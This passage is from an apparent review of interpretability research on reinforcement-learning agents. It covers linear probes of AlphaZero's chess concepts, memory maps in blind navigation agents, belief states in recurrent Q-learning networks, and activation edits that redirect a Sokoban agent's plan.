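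AlphaZero's play changed in the same period. It had almost no preference among opening moves for the first 25,000 training steps, but by step 60,000 it had adopted most of the standard opening moves. The exact timing depends on the training set-up, and McGrath and colleagues expect it to shift if the self-play games use newer or older copies of the network.

The probes also detected checks and possible captures of the queen, with accuracy increasing over the early layers. Part of this increase comes from the network's design, because each filter covers three squares by three and passes information only to neighbouring squares. A bishop's move across the whole board therefore takes several layers to compute. The researchers confirmed this by breaking a layer's activations into a small number of recurring patterns, a method that needs no predefined concepts. One pattern in the first layer marked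 diagonal moves of up to three squares, and patterns in later layers marked longer ones. Another pattern, in the third layer, showed how many of the opponent's pieces could move to each square.

Mate threats became more readable all the way through the network. McGrath and colleagues define a mate threat as a position in which the opponent could give checkmate immediately if the player to move passed. Chess doesn't allow passing, so the concept describes a hypothetical situation, but a player has to know what the opponent is about to do to choose a good move. The researchers conclude that training produced at least one move of look-ahead inside the network, even though AlphaZero has a separate search for that purpose.

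### Concepts that fade or never appear

In well-trained networks, Stockfish's scores for threats, material and *imbalance* were easiest to read in an early layer and became much harder to read in later ones. Imbalance compares combinations of pieces, for example a pair of bishops against a bishop and a knight. The later layers may have discarded the information about all three scores after using it, or encoded it in a form that cannot be recovered with a weighted sum.

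By contrast, a cruder measure of material became easier to read from the network with depth. This measure is the difference between the two sides' points, counting 1 for a pawn, 3 for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen. The late layers evidently still represented who had more material. A plausible explanation is that training moved the network away from Stockfish's way of scoring material, which changes with the phase of the game.

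The point count also shows that the penalty can lower a probe's score even when the information is present in linear form. Probes could easily read the points for one side everywhere, even in the input, but they could read the difference between the sides only after training. The difference is a weighted sum of the same input, so in principle a linear probe could compute it exactly. Doing so requires hundreds of nonzero weights, however, which the penalty discourages. McGrath and colleagues conclude that training produced a more compact encoding of the difference.

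The probes never recovered some concepts with much accuracy, and a disproportionate number of these involved pawns. One was the number of a player's own pawns on squares of the same colour as that player's only bishop, which chess manuals treat as a problem because the pawns block the bishop. Perhaps AlphaZero wins without keeping count of these pawns, as an interface account would suggest. But there are usually more pawns on the board than other pieces, so information about them may be spread over more activations, and the probes' penalty on using many activations may hide it. The probes can't distinguish these explanations.

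Human concepts also fade in the deeper layers of at least one other chess network. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) examined a 270-million-parameter transformer that plays at grandmaster level. Concepts such as control of the centre and knight outposts could be read from its early layers with up to 85% accuracy, but from its deeper layers with only 50 to 65%. Anyone who examined only the last layer of such a network would underestimate what it had computed.

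### Twelve positions with a queen to take

McGrath and colleagues also examined the largest errors of the probe for Stockfish's total score at layer 10 of the fully trained network. They looked at the worst 0.05% of its predictions, about 15 of the 30,000 test positions. In 12 of these, the prediction was more favourable to White than Stockfish's score, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen.

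Silver and colleagues explain that Stockfish's evaluation is considered accurate only in "quiet" positions, with no captures or checks pending. Stockfish therefore runs a special search to resolve captures before it applies the evaluation. Without this search, an evaluation in the middle of a queen exchange would count a queen that is about to be captured. AlphaZero has no such step, so its network may have to evaluate a position halfway through an exchange, and it does better if it takes the coming capture into account.

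In these positions, the probe's error probably came from accurate information in the network that the target score omitted. This was the first combination of concept, layer and training stage that the researchers tried, so they are less likely to have picked a lucky example. The sample is only a dozen positions, and most errors may be ordinary failures of the probe. But the case shows that r² against a human formula is a poor measure of how accurately a network represents chess, because a network could have matched Stockfish's score perfectly only by leaving out the capture.

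### How concepts come to predict value

The probes ask what one can read from the activations. McGrath and colleagues also asked how well human concepts predict AlphaZero's value output. They calculated the concepts directly from each position and fitted

v̂ = tanh(w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + b)

to the network's value v at each stage of training. The function tanh keeps the prediction between −1 and 1, and each weight shows how strongly the value estimate goes with one concept when the others stay the same.

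A model was fitted to predict AlphaZero's value output from only the differences in numbers of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens. After 128,000 training steps, its weights approached the conventional piece values, which AlphaZero had not been given. Among Stockfish's broader concepts, material began to predict the value output at 16,000 steps. King safety, threats and mobility (how freely the pieces can move) followed from 32,000 steps onward. Space, which measures safe squares in the centre, came late and had a small weight, and imbalance contributed almost nothing.

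Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and a co-author of the study, described a similar order. Before he saw the other results, he examined 100 games between each pair of successive versions of AlphaZero. The version from 16,000 steps lost to the one from 32,000 mainly because it misjudged material. Between 32,000 and 64,000 steps, the main improvement he saw was in king safety. He also thought that tactical skill developed before positional skill. A test with 1,000 games from each kind of opening gave this only slight support. Between 32,000 and 64,000 steps, AlphaZero's rating rose by 365 points in the tactical openings and by 343 in the positional ones.

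Reward offers a simple explanation for the order. While both sides regularly leave pieces undefended, material decides most games, and subtler advantages hardly affect the result. Once the players stop losing pieces for nothing, king safety explains more of the variation in results. If this is correct, the distinctions that help an agent earn reward change as its opponent improves, and an agent that plays against itself faces a series of different tasks under the same reward.

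The order and location of the concepts were very similar in a second training run that started from different random weights. Training runs did differ in some move preferences. On the third move of the Ruy Lopez, a common opening, Black has two good replies, a knight move and a pawn move. Chess theory regards them as about equally good, so reward provides little reason to prefer either. After a million training steps, two of four networks gave the knight move a probability of about 90%, and the other two gave the pawn move almost as much. The agreement on concepts suggests that they don't depend on random differences between runs, but both of the probed networks had the same design, training method and input format, any of which could have contributed to the agreement.

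### The board, the rules and the evaluation

"Human concepts" covers three kinds of target, and a successful probe means something different for each.

| Target | Examples | What settles the correct answer | What a successful probe shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| The board | Where the pieces stand, how many each side has | The input | The layer has kept the information |
| Consequences of the rules | Checks, possible queen captures, mate threats | The rules of chess | The layer makes a fact accessible that the input only implies |
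| Evaluations | King safety, Stockfish's total score | A formula that people wrote and tuned | The activations agree with a human estimate of who is better |

AlphaZero receives the whole board as input, so a probe that finds a piece in a late layer shows only that the network preserved the information. McGrath and colleagues correlated single activations with the input over 1.4 million positions and found one that responded to opposing pawns in the centre in every layer from 1 to 20. The network's residual connections make it easy to carry such information forward. Other activations changed their role between layers, including one that responded at first to an enemy bishop near the centre and in the last layers to a knight attacking a central square.

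Facts about the board that the network preserves would count against the strong reading of the interface theory only if they didn't affect the result of the game. The position of a piece usually does affect it. A better test would be the total number of moves played so far, which AlphaZero receives as an input. Apart from a cap on very long games, this number has no bearing on who wins, because a separate counter handles the rule that ends a game after 50 moves without progress. But McGrath and colleagues' list of concepts doesn't include the move count. People developed the concepts on the list because they help to win games, so under either theory, training a network to win would tend to make it encode them.

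The study's best evidence of veridical representation comes from concepts that follow from the rules of chess. Whether a position contains a mate threat, for example, is a fact about chess and doesn't depend on anybody's judgement. The network doesn't receive the rules as input and has to learn how the pieces move from the games and the search's move probabilities. The probes also detected checks, queen captures and mate threats separately. This would not be possible if the network encoded only value, since a position where mate is coming and one where the queen is lost could have the same value. The separation condition already requires a strong player to distinguish many of these facts, because they call for different replies. The probes show that the network represents the distinctions in a form that matches the rules closely enough for a weighted sum of its activations to detect them.

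The probing results don't rule out shortcuts. In human games, a mate threat often involves an enemy queen close to an exposed king. If the network encoded only that pattern, a probe would predict mate threats quite well on ordinary positions but fail when a single pawn blocked the mating line. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that a probe cannot distinguish a concept from another quantity that correlates with it. Editing positions to change one concept at a time would help, but many chess concepts are hard to change separately. For example, if a queen shields its king from attack, moving the queen out of danger puts the king in check.

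Evaluations are the least informative about veridicality. Stockfish 8's score is a weighted sum of handcrafted features, with weights its designers tuned to make the program stronger. The score is only a guide to the position's true value. AlphaZero's value output also estimates who is better, so a probe for Stockfish's score could succeed by reading an early version of AlphaZero's own value estimate. A probe would have the same success on an interface that encoded only expected payoff.

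Poor agreement with Stockfish's evaluation is equally hard to interpret. Stockfish won none of the 100 games in a match against AlphaZero, so where the two disagree, the human formula may well be less accurate. The same problem affects mixed concepts such as threats, which combine facts about attacked pieces with a judgement of how much each attack matters. When a probe for threats does badly, the network may lack the facts or may weigh them differently. McGrath and colleagues think missing facts are a less likely explanation, because their probes easily found specific threats.

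A probe can score highly on any of these targets even if the network does not use the information. To test this, McGrath and colleagues suggested changing the activations that a probe reads and observing the effect, but warned that this might put the network into states it never normally reaches. Other researchers have since run interventions on Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero. A related study examined how an AlphaZero agent for the board game Hex uses concepts.

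### Concepts that human players lack

Probes can find only the concepts researchers think to look for. When McGrath and colleagues divided the activations into recurring patterns without using predefined concepts, they couldn't explain most of the patterns in the later layers. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) searched for concepts that AlphaZero uses and human players don't.

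Their method starts from AlphaZero's search. In a given position, the search prefers one line of play to others, and the researchers assumed that some concept explains the preference. They looked for a direction in the activations, a vector v with as few nonzero entries as possible, that satisfies

v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ

at every step t, where z⁺ₜ are the activations along the preferred line and z⁻ₜ those along a worse one. In words, the concept must be at least as strongly present at each step of the better line. If the better line works by avoiding something, such as the loss of a piece, they reversed the inequality. They ignored pairs of lines that the search rated about equal, and compared the preferred line with several worse ones that branched off at different points.

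The method was checked on known concepts, which it had to recover from labelled positions. The reported test accuracies were 0.99 for concepts about the pieces and 0.76 for Stockfish's concepts at layer 19.

A direction that separates a few dozen pairs of positions is easy to find in a space with thousands of dimensions, so most of the directions could be meaningless. The researchers therefore tested whether each concept could be taught to another network that had no prior knowledge of it. They gave that network positions that exemplified the concept and checked whether its play in similar positions improved. This test removed 97.6% of the directions. A test for novelty removed 27.1% of the rest, which left fewer than 2% of the original directions.

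The novelty test compares activations from AlphaZero's own games with activations from human games. The journal version of the paper, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025), explains the reasoning behind the test by comparing the rank of the two sets, which is the number of independent directions each set spans. The comparison used 17,184 positions from each source. AlphaZero's games spanned fewer directions than grandmasters' games at the input, but more at layer 19 and in the part of the network that selects moves. AlphaZero's games therefore produce some combinations of activations that the human games in the sample don't, although a higher rank alone doesn't show that these combinations correspond to useful ideas.

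In one of the resulting examples, White's queen and rooks are aimed at a weakened black king. According to Schut and colleagues, most players would continue the attack by capturing a pawn with a rook. AlphaZero instead withdraws the queen to the back rank and begins slowly regrouping on the other side of the board, the only plan that keeps its advantage. The researchers roughly describe the concept as manoeuvring pieces across the whole board, but they warn that any such label oversimplifies it.

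Schut and colleagues then tried to teach the concepts to four grandmasters. *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a Lichess blog post, names the players as Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. They studied positions that illustrated a concept, together with AlphaZero's moves. Schut and colleagues write that the results "suggest an improvement" in finding the moves AlphaZero would choose, a suitably cautious claim for a study with four participants. The grandmasters' comments also indicated that they understood and appreciated AlphaZero's plans.

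If people can learn these concepts and apply them in new positions, the concepts are probably about chess and not accidents of one network's weights. They may still be interface categories, meaning groups of positions where the same kind of plan works. The selection process favours such categories because the teachability filter keeps a direction only if it helps another agent play. The grandmasters' test measured agreement with AlphaZero, so a player could also have improved their score by learning one of AlphaZero's mistaken preferences.

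## Maps and beliefs in agents that cannot see the whole state

Probes for the pieces on AlphaZero's board could show only what the network had kept from its input. Partial observation allows a stronger test. Suppose a robot bumped into a locked door a hundred steps ago, and its current input contains no information about the door. A probe can then find the door only in the robot's memory, provided the network inferred that something was there and kept that information through a hundred memory updates.

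In most of these agents, the memory is the *hidden state* of a recurrent network, a list of numbers that the network recalculates at every step from the previous list and the new input. Even with random weights, a hidden state retains some information about recent inputs, so an untrained network is as important a control here as it was for the chess probes. Here we ask whether the memory represents the current state, including parts that the agent can no longer observe, whereas Cifuentes's theorem concerned how the world changes.

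### Blind agents in unfamiliar houses

Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, trained agents that could not see, hear or feel their surroundings. Each agent started in a virtual copy of a real building and had to reach a target such as "5 metres north and 2 metres west of the start". It could move forward 25 centimetres, turn 10 degrees left or right, or stop. It succeeded if it stopped within 20 centimetres of the target in at most 2,000 steps.

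At each step, the agent received the target's coordinates, its own position and heading relative to the start, its last action, and its distance from the target once that fell below half a metre. These readings contained no errors, so the agent always had its exact position, but it had to work out where the walls and furniture were.

For every step except stopping, the reward was

r = d − d′ − 0.001,

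where d and d′ are the lengths of the shortest walkable route to the target before and after the step. Stopping at the target earned 2.5. This counts as reward-only training, because the agent had no map to copy and no observations to predict. But the simulator calculated d from the full floor plan, so the reward carried a lot of information about the layout. A step around a sofa could earn a reward even if it took the agent further from the target in a straight line.

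The agents did not have that information during testing, when they received no reward and had to navigate 18 buildings they had never entered. Anything in their memory about those buildings had to come from their own movements. After about 2 billion training steps in 483 other scenes, they reached the target in 95.1% of test journeys.

Their routes were moderately efficient. The shortest possible distance divided by the distance travelled averaged 62.9%, counting failures as zero. An agent with a depth camera, trained on a larger set of buildings, scored 83%. Wijmans and colleagues also tested a simple program that heads for the target and follows the wall around any obstacle. It scored only 46%, even with an oracle telling it whether to go left or right at each wall.

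The blind agents relied on a long memory. When the researchers rebuilt the hidden state from only the latest observation, success fell almost to zero. Performance kept improving until the rebuilt memory covered about 1,000 steps, in which an agent travels 89 metres on average. The exact number is uncertain because the agents had not trained with a shortened memory. Agents trained with a shortened memory performed better at the same memory length, but even those with 256 steps, the longest memory that was practical to train, did not match the agents with unlimited memory.

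### Collisions, shortcuts and floor plans

The agents had no collision sensor, but they could infer a collision when they tried to move forward and their position hardly changed. The current input doesn't include the previous position, so detecting this requires memory. A linear probe on the hidden state predicted whether the last action had caused a collision with an accuracy of 98%, compared with 50% for guessing. Using only ten of the hidden state's 3,072 numbers, a probe still reached 96%.

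Wijmans and colleagues tested whether the memory also held information about the building by giving one agent's memory to another. The first agent walked from a start S to a target T. A second agent with the same design and senses then started at S, with the first agent's final hidden state as its memory, and had to reach T. The researchers trained the second agent to use such memories and left the first unchanged.

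The second agent's efficiency was 85%, compared with 62.9% for the first. This gap overstates the value of the memory, partly because the researchers excluded journeys that the first agent had failed, which raises the average. They also trained second agents that started with either an empty memory or the memory of an untrained network moved along the same path. These two controls performed about equally well, and the first agent's memory improved efficiency by 13 points over both.

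The memory was equally useful for travelling from T back to S, so it was more than a list of moves to repeat. It also let the second agent skip the first agent's excursions, which were loops that took 101 steps on average. Some of the second agent's route crossed floor that the first had never visited, but it stayed close to the first agent's path. On journeys where the first agent had been inefficient, the second was on average only 0.32 metres from that path on the way to T and 0.55 metres on the way back. Both tests used the same endpoints, so a memory of one usable passage between S and T could explain much of this. A new target elsewhere in the building would be a better test for a general map.

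Wijmans and colleagues also trained a separate network, called a decoder, to draw a floor plan from the first agent's final memory. They scored only the parts of the drawing within 2.5 metres of places the agent had reached. The score was *intersection over union*, the area marked on both the drawn and true plans divided by the area marked on at least one of them. If each plan has 40 marked squares and 20 of these are marked on both, the score is 20/60, or 33%. The average score was 32.5% with the trained agent's memory and 12.5% with an untrained network's memory.

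These plans are therefore rough, and some of their accuracy came from the decoder. When an agent had walked along one wall, the decoder often added a parallel wall to make a corridor, because it had learned from other houses that this was likely. Wijmans and colleagues acknowledge that such predictions require the memory but that the memory alone is not enough. The collision probe is simple enough to meet Li and colleagues' definition, but the floor-plan decoder is not, because it is a deep network that has itself learned how buildings are laid out.

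### What the navigators left out

The memory preserved excursions less well than the rest of the journey. A decoder trained to mark every place an agent had visited gave lower probabilities to places on excursions. Presumably an agent that has left a dead end needs to remember not to go back in, but no longer needs to remember the dead end's shape.

Predictions of the agent's future position were better than chance 10 steps ahead, but failed over longer periods when the agent was going to turn back. As Wijmans and colleagues point out, an agent that already knew a route was a dead end would not have taken it. The failure is therefore what we would expect if the memory contained only what the agent had discovered so far.

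In another experiment, the researchers kept the same reward and network but trained each agent in a single building with fixed coordinates. These agents learned almost perfectly efficient routes and did not follow walls, but they never reached the target in a new building. In one familiar building, an agent's coordinates identify its whole situation, so the network can store the layout in its weights and the agent doesn't have to discover it on each journey. When an agent trains in hundreds of buildings, the same coordinates can require different actions, and it can choose the right one only by remembering earlier collisions.

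The results for agents with a depth camera were inconclusive. The table gives the main measurements from both kinds of agent.

| What a probe or decoder recovered | Trained agent's memory | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Blind agent: whether the last action caused a collision (accuracy) | 98% | 50%, guessing |
| Blind agent: its position 100 steps earlier (average error) | 1.0 m | 3.2 m, memory from another journey |
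| Blind agent: floor plan (intersection over union) | 32.5% | 12.5%, untrained network |
| Sighted agent: floor plan (intersection over union) | 40.1% | 42.9%, untrained network |
| Sighted agent: floor plan (accuracy averaged over open and blocked areas) | 61.8% | 53.1%, untrained network |

Training made the sighted agent's memory slightly worse for drawing floor plans by one measure and better by the other. The untrained network's 42.9% shows how much layout information camera images can leave in a memory without any learning. Wijmans and colleagues suspect that agents build maps only when the problem has no easier solution. A camera shows the obstacles ahead when the agent has to avoid them, so the agent has less need to remember them.

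### Belief states in networks that learn values

The blind agents' memories can be compared with a floor plan, but a floor plan doesn't show how sure an agent should be. A belief state does, because it consists of probabilities. If b is the belief before action a, and the agent then observes o′, the new belief is

b′(s′) ∝ O(o′ | s′) × Σ T(s′ | s, a) b(s),

where the sum runs over all previous states s. T is the probability that the action leads from s to s′, and O is the probability of the observation in s′. The symbol ∝ means that we rescale the results so that they add up to 1.

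Suppose a robot in a corridor knows it is one step from a crossroads. It tries to move forward, but its wheels can slip, so it advances with probability 0.7, stays put with probability 0.2 and rolls back one step with probability 0.1. If it then sees plain corridor, it can't be at the crossroads, so the other two probabilities, 0.2 and 0.1, are rescaled to 2/3 and 1/3. The robot has to repeat this calculation at every step to keep its belief correct.

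*Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments* (Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst, 2022) tested whether training on reward makes a recurrent network's hidden state follow this calculation. The agents learned action values with a recurrent version of deep Q-learning and never received the belief or the true state. The researchers knew the rules of each environment, so they could calculate the belief or approximate it with a large sample of possible states.

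They compared the hidden state H with the belief B by *mutual information*, which measures any kind of dependence between two quantities:

I(H; B) = average of log₂ [p(h, b) / (p(h) p(b))].

If the hidden state and the belief are independent, the fraction is always 1 and the mutual information is zero. If there are 102 equally likely beliefs and the hidden state identifies the right one, the fraction is always 102 and the mutual information is log₂ 102, or 6.67 bits. The researchers estimated a lower bound on the mutual information by training another network to distinguish real pairs of hidden state and belief from shuffled ones.

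One environment was a T-shaped maze with a 50-cell corridor. A signal at the start showed which way to turn at the end to find a treasure worth 4. Mutual information rose during training and reached about 6.5 bits in the best agents, close to the maximum of 6.67. No network with less than 5 bits earned the highest possible return.

This is far more information than the agent needs to choose its actions. If it can recognise the crossroads, it only has to remember whether to turn up or down, which takes one bit. But it was learning values, which depend on the distance to the goal, as they did in the maze with the pit. To estimate them correctly, the network has to track the agent's progress along the corridor. Lambrechts and colleagues also note that action values generally require more information about the past than the best policy does.

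Networks with more information about the belief also tended to get higher returns. The correlation was 0.82 in this maze and between 0.53 and 0.60 in four other environments: a longer maze, a maze with random movements and two simulated mountain hikes. In the hikes, the agent received only noisy readings of its altitude and had to infer its position. In one hike, it also had to infer which way it was facing. These correlations don't establish that better beliefs caused higher returns, since training could improve both.

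### Irrelevant variables fade

In a further experiment, Lambrechts and colleagues tested the interface prediction more directly by adding variables that drifted at random and had no effect on the reward or the rest of the environment. The agent received noisy readings of these variables. During training, mutual information with the belief rose for relevant variables and fell for irrelevant ones. Both trends continued long after the agent had learned the optimal policy in the maze.

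However, with four irrelevant variables in the maze, the hidden state still contained more information about them than about the relevant ones at the end of training. The irrelevant variables could take a much wider range of values, so there was more information about them to retain. The experiment therefore supports a gradual but incomplete loss of irrelevant information.

If gradients leave irrelevant distinctions alone, as argued earlier, we would not expect even a gradual loss. Recurrent networks may differ for two reasons. To track a drifting variable, the network must combine each new reading with its previous estimate, and reward does not maintain that calculation when the variable is irrelevant. Noise from an irrelevant variable can also make the estimated values less accurate, in which case training will reduce the variable's influence.

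Like Dalla Riva's theorem, mutual information concerns which states receive different codes, not whether the relations between the codes match those in the world. Lambrechts and colleagues cite related evidence from Mikulik and colleagues (2020), who studied recurrent agents trained on many related tasks. Mikulik and colleagues could translate the agents' hidden states into the optimal policy's summary of the past, and back, with little error.

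The researchers also measured mutual information with the belief when the agents acted more randomly than usual. It was lower when the actions were more random, but it rose during training even when they were completely random. Exploration during training probably helped, because it exposed the agents to histories that their final policies would rarely produce.

*Belief-State RWKV for Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) builds a belief into the agent's design instead of leaving it to emerge in training. It divides the recurrent state into an estimate and a measure of its uncertainty, so finding those two parts in such an agent would provide little evidence about what reward produces in an ordinary network.

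### Position in a foraging world

The mazes and hikes are small, and their designers knew which variables mattered. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues, 2025) studies memory in a larger environment called ForageWorld. An agent lives on a 96 by 96 grid but sees only the 9 by 11 squares around it. It has to find cows to eat and water to drink, sleep when tired and avoid predators. Cows become scarce where the agent has eaten them, so it has to leave a patch and return later. Each life takes place in a newly generated arena.

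The reward at each step depends on the agent's health, food, water and energy. It is 0.5 if all four are above half their maximum, and drops by 0.2 for each one below half. The agents learned with PPO and had a recurrent memory of 512 numbers. They explored in widening loops from their starting point, then travelled more directly between food patches they had already found. In 7,978 decisions about which patch to revisit, they tended to choose patches they had visited recently and where they had seen more cows. Agents without a recurrent memory performed much worse.

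The researchers used linear decoders to recover information from the agent's hidden state about its position up to 50 to 100 steps into the past and future. They describe this as evidence of memory and planning that emerged without a world model. In a 2026 summary under the same title, Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan emphasise that the agents had no training objective for planning.

But these agents were also trained to output their coordinates relative to their starting point, with a penalty on the squared distance from the true coordinates. The true coordinates are labels for the state of the world, so this was not reward-only training. When Simmons-Edler and colleagues removed this objective, their decoders did no better than chance. They concluded that PPO alone had not enabled the network to encode its position.

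The successful decoding is therefore evidence about what a position label can produce, and it is weaker evidence of planning than it first appears. An agent near the eastern edge of the arena can hardly go further east, so information about its current position could be enough to predict its future position better than chance.

The agents trained without the position objective are more informative about the effects of reward. They did worse than the agents with it in large arenas but not in small ones, and their movements looked much the same. They may have navigated by something other than coordinates, such as remembered landmarks, or they may have encoded position in a form that a linear decoder could not read. The researchers could not log the locations of all the trees, rocks and lakes, which limited their study of landmarks.

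The failure to encode position in ForageWorld may not generalize to other reward-trained agents. Wijmans and colleagues cite work by Bruce and colleagues (2018), whose recurrent agents learned to locate themselves when trained to navigate a single environment. In a different foraging task, *World Models Unlock Optimal Foraging Strategies in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) reports that a model-free PPO agent wandered, while an agent with a learned world model came close to the optimal strategy.

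### Flags and teammates

In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) probed agents that had to keep track of other players as well as places. The agents played Capture the Flag, in which two teams try to take each other's flag and carry it home, in a modified version of the video game Quake III Arena. Every game used a new map. Each agent sees only the view from its own position, so its teammate and opponents are often out of sight.

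The researchers defined 40 yes-or-no features of the game, such as whether the agent's teammate held the flag, and applied each at five different times from the recent past to the near future. They trained 200 linear probes on the agents' hidden states. A probe's score was the chance that it would rate a random moment when the feature was true above one when it was false, so guessing would score 50%. The probe for whether both flags had been dropped away from their bases scored 91%. A probe for the same feature scored 70% on a simpler agent that had trained only against copies of itself.

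The hidden state also contained single units that responded to specific facts. One was active when the agent's teammate was carrying the flag, and almost never otherwise. This information was spread across many units early in training and became concentrated in one only later. A payoff-based encoding would not obviously need a separate code for this fact, since many different situations can give a team the same chance of winning.

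However, training gave the agents unusually strong reasons to track such facts. When Jaderberg and colleagues rewarded a basic agent only for the result of each game, it learned nothing. They gave the main agents an internal reward for each of 13 events, including a teammate picking up the flag and an opponent capturing it. The sizes of these rewards evolved in a population of 30 agents, in which losing agents copied winning ones with small random changes. Predicting these rewards already gives an agent a reason to track who holds each flag.

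The agents also had two auxiliary tasks. They learned to predict the next reward, which is compatible with reward-only training, and to change the pixels on the screen, which used a training signal from observations. The researchers' claim that these concepts emerged "purely through RL-based training" is therefore true only if we count all these signals as part of reinforcement learning. The game also displays some information about the flags on screen, so not every probe tested memory. Probes for past events are better evidence for memory, and the agents encoded features related to the past particularly well.

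### An interface in content but not in form

Interface theory makes one claim about which parts of the world an agent represents and another about the form of the representation. Results for recurrent agents mostly support the first claim. Information about irrelevant variables declined in Lambrechts's value networks, and Wijmans's navigation agents forgot detours that no longer mattered. These omissions made the memory incomplete, but the information it did contain, such as whether a step had ended in a collision, was often accurate.

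The memory transfer in blind navigation is good evidence against a strict version of the claim that internal states group situations by payoff. The researchers copied the first agent's memory once the agent had reached its target, when the best action is always to stop and stopping is always worth 2.5. An encoding that grouped situations only by their current payoff would have given every completed journey the same code, whatever the building. That code could not have helped another agent find a shorter route or the way back.

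A weaker version of the theory is consistent with this result. The information about walls had been useful until just before the agent arrived, and nothing in training pushed the network to erase it then. If reward over whole journeys determines what an agent learns to remember, its memory should contain facts about the building and keep the ones that help it reach targets. In this version, reward determines which things the agent represents, but the representation can still match the world because the agent needs accurate information about those things.

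This conclusion rests mainly on the blind navigators and the value networks, because the ForageWorld and Capture the Flag agents had training signals besides reward. The conclusion also depends on what the agents could observe. The blind navigators had to remember obstacles because they could not see them, and there was no clear evidence of a similar map in agents with a camera.

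## Experiments that test whether an agent uses what it encodes

Finding out whether an agent uses what it encodes usually requires an intervention. The probe for mate threats in AlphaZero's network, for example, would have scored just as well if later layers had not used the activations that the probe read.

### What researchers can change

The pool robot from the earlier example is standing in a green pool with a salinity of 20 grams. We want to know whether its encoding of salinity makes it settle.

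One option is to change the input, for example by making the meter show 35. If the robot now walks on, its choice depends on the meter, but we don't know which activations carried the effect. The edited input may also never occur in practice. In the training region no pool is both green and very salty, so the robot might be reacting to the odd combination. An edit that removes something also has to put something else in its place, and the replacement can have its own effects.

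We can also leave the input alone and edit the activations, either by erasing some of them or, as in the earlier example, by pushing them until a probe reads 35. This tests the internal encoding directly. But the edit may put the network into an abnormal state, as McGrath and colleagues warned, so a robot that walks away may simply be malfunctioning. An important control for this is a push of the same size in a random direction. If the edit doesn't change the robot's behavior, the result is ambiguous too, because the network may hold a second copy of the salinity, or the probe may have found the wrong direction.

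*Activation patching* copies activations from one run into another, for example from a run in which the robot stood in a pool with a salinity of 35 grams. The network itself produced each copied value, although the mixture of the two runs may be new. The interpretation of the result depends on how the runs differ. If the 35-gram pool was clear, the copied activations may encode its colour as well as its salinity.

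### A plan spread over a Sokoban board

In the puzzle Sokoban, the player must push every box onto a target. The player can't pull boxes, so pushing one into a corner can make the level unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) examined a model-free agent that plays on an 8 by 8 grid with four boxes and four targets. The agent sees the whole board and learned from reward over 250 million steps.

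Its design, the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), comes from a 2019 study by Arthur Guez and colleagues. The network has three recurrent layers, each holding 32 numbers for every square of the board. Each layer updates a square's numbers using those of the square and its neighbours, so the network's internal grid lines up with the board. All three layers run three times before each move, and Bush and colleagues call each run through the layers a *tick*. DRC agents solve more levels when they get extra time before their first move, which suggests, but doesn't prove, that they plan.

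Bush and colleagues looked for two concepts on each square. One is whether the agent will step onto the square later in the level and, if so, in which direction it will be moving. The other is whether the agent will push a box off the square, and in which direction. Each concept has five values: up, down, left, right and never. The researchers could label the squares only after the agent had finished playing, because the labels depend on its later moves.

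A linear probe with 160 weights read each concept from the 32 numbers for a single square. These probes were far more accurate than probes that received the raw board. Also giving the probes the numbers for the eight neighbouring squares hardly improved their accuracy, so the network apparently stores each part of the plan at the square it concerns.

The decoded directions usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets. Over successive ticks, several paths grew at once, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. In some levels, the decoded plan first followed the obvious route, then switched to a longer one because the obvious one was blocked. In others, it switched a box to a different target. The researchers selected these examples, but they also found supporting evidence in an average over 1,000 levels. When they kept the agent still for its first five steps, which gave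 it 15 extra ticks, the decoded plan predicted the agent's later actions steadily better.

### Redirecting the plan

Even an accurate prediction of the agent's moves could come from activations that don't cause them. Bush and colleagues therefore built levels with a short route and a long one, and tried to make the agent take the long one. On each square of the short route they changed the activations g to

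g′ = g + w,

where w is the list of probe weights for "never". They also added the weights for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route. They did not mark the rest of that route, so the agent still had to work it out.

One set of levels had two routes for the agent to walk, and the other had two routes for a box. The table shows how often the agent solved the level by the long route. The researchers made the random edits with the weights of untrained probes, scaled to a similar size.

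| Layer edited | Agent's route, trained probe | Agent's route, random edit | Box's route, trained probe | Box's route, random edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

A control is necessary because random edits alone made the agent take the longer route about 30% of the time in most conditions, and the rate varied greatly from one random probe to another. The trained probes did better than the random ones in every layer, though the margin for boxes in the first layer was modest. Each set of 200 levels consisted of only 25 handmade designs in eight orientations.

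Probes became able to read the agent's plan at about the same stage of training as the agent began to benefit from extra thinking time. Every million steps for the first 50 million steps of training, Bush and colleagues measured how accurately probes could read the plan. They also counted how many more levels out of 1,000 the agent solved when it first had to stand still for five steps. The two measures were strongly correlated. We would expect this if the agent used the time to improve its plan, although many other abilities also improve early in training.

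Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, ran similar tests on a DRC agent that they had trained themselves. The two studies are not fully independent, because they share an author and Taufeeque's group adapted part of its probe design from Bush's. But this group used hard levels from a standard collection, which a greedy player cannot solve, and a more precise edit. Instead of always adding the same vector, they made the smallest change that would raise the probe's reading to a chosen value α. For probe weights p and activations h, they added

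p × max(0, α − h·p) / ‖p‖².

For example, with weights (1, 2) and activations (3, 1), the reading is 5. Adding the weights to the activations gives (4, 3) and raises the reading to 10.

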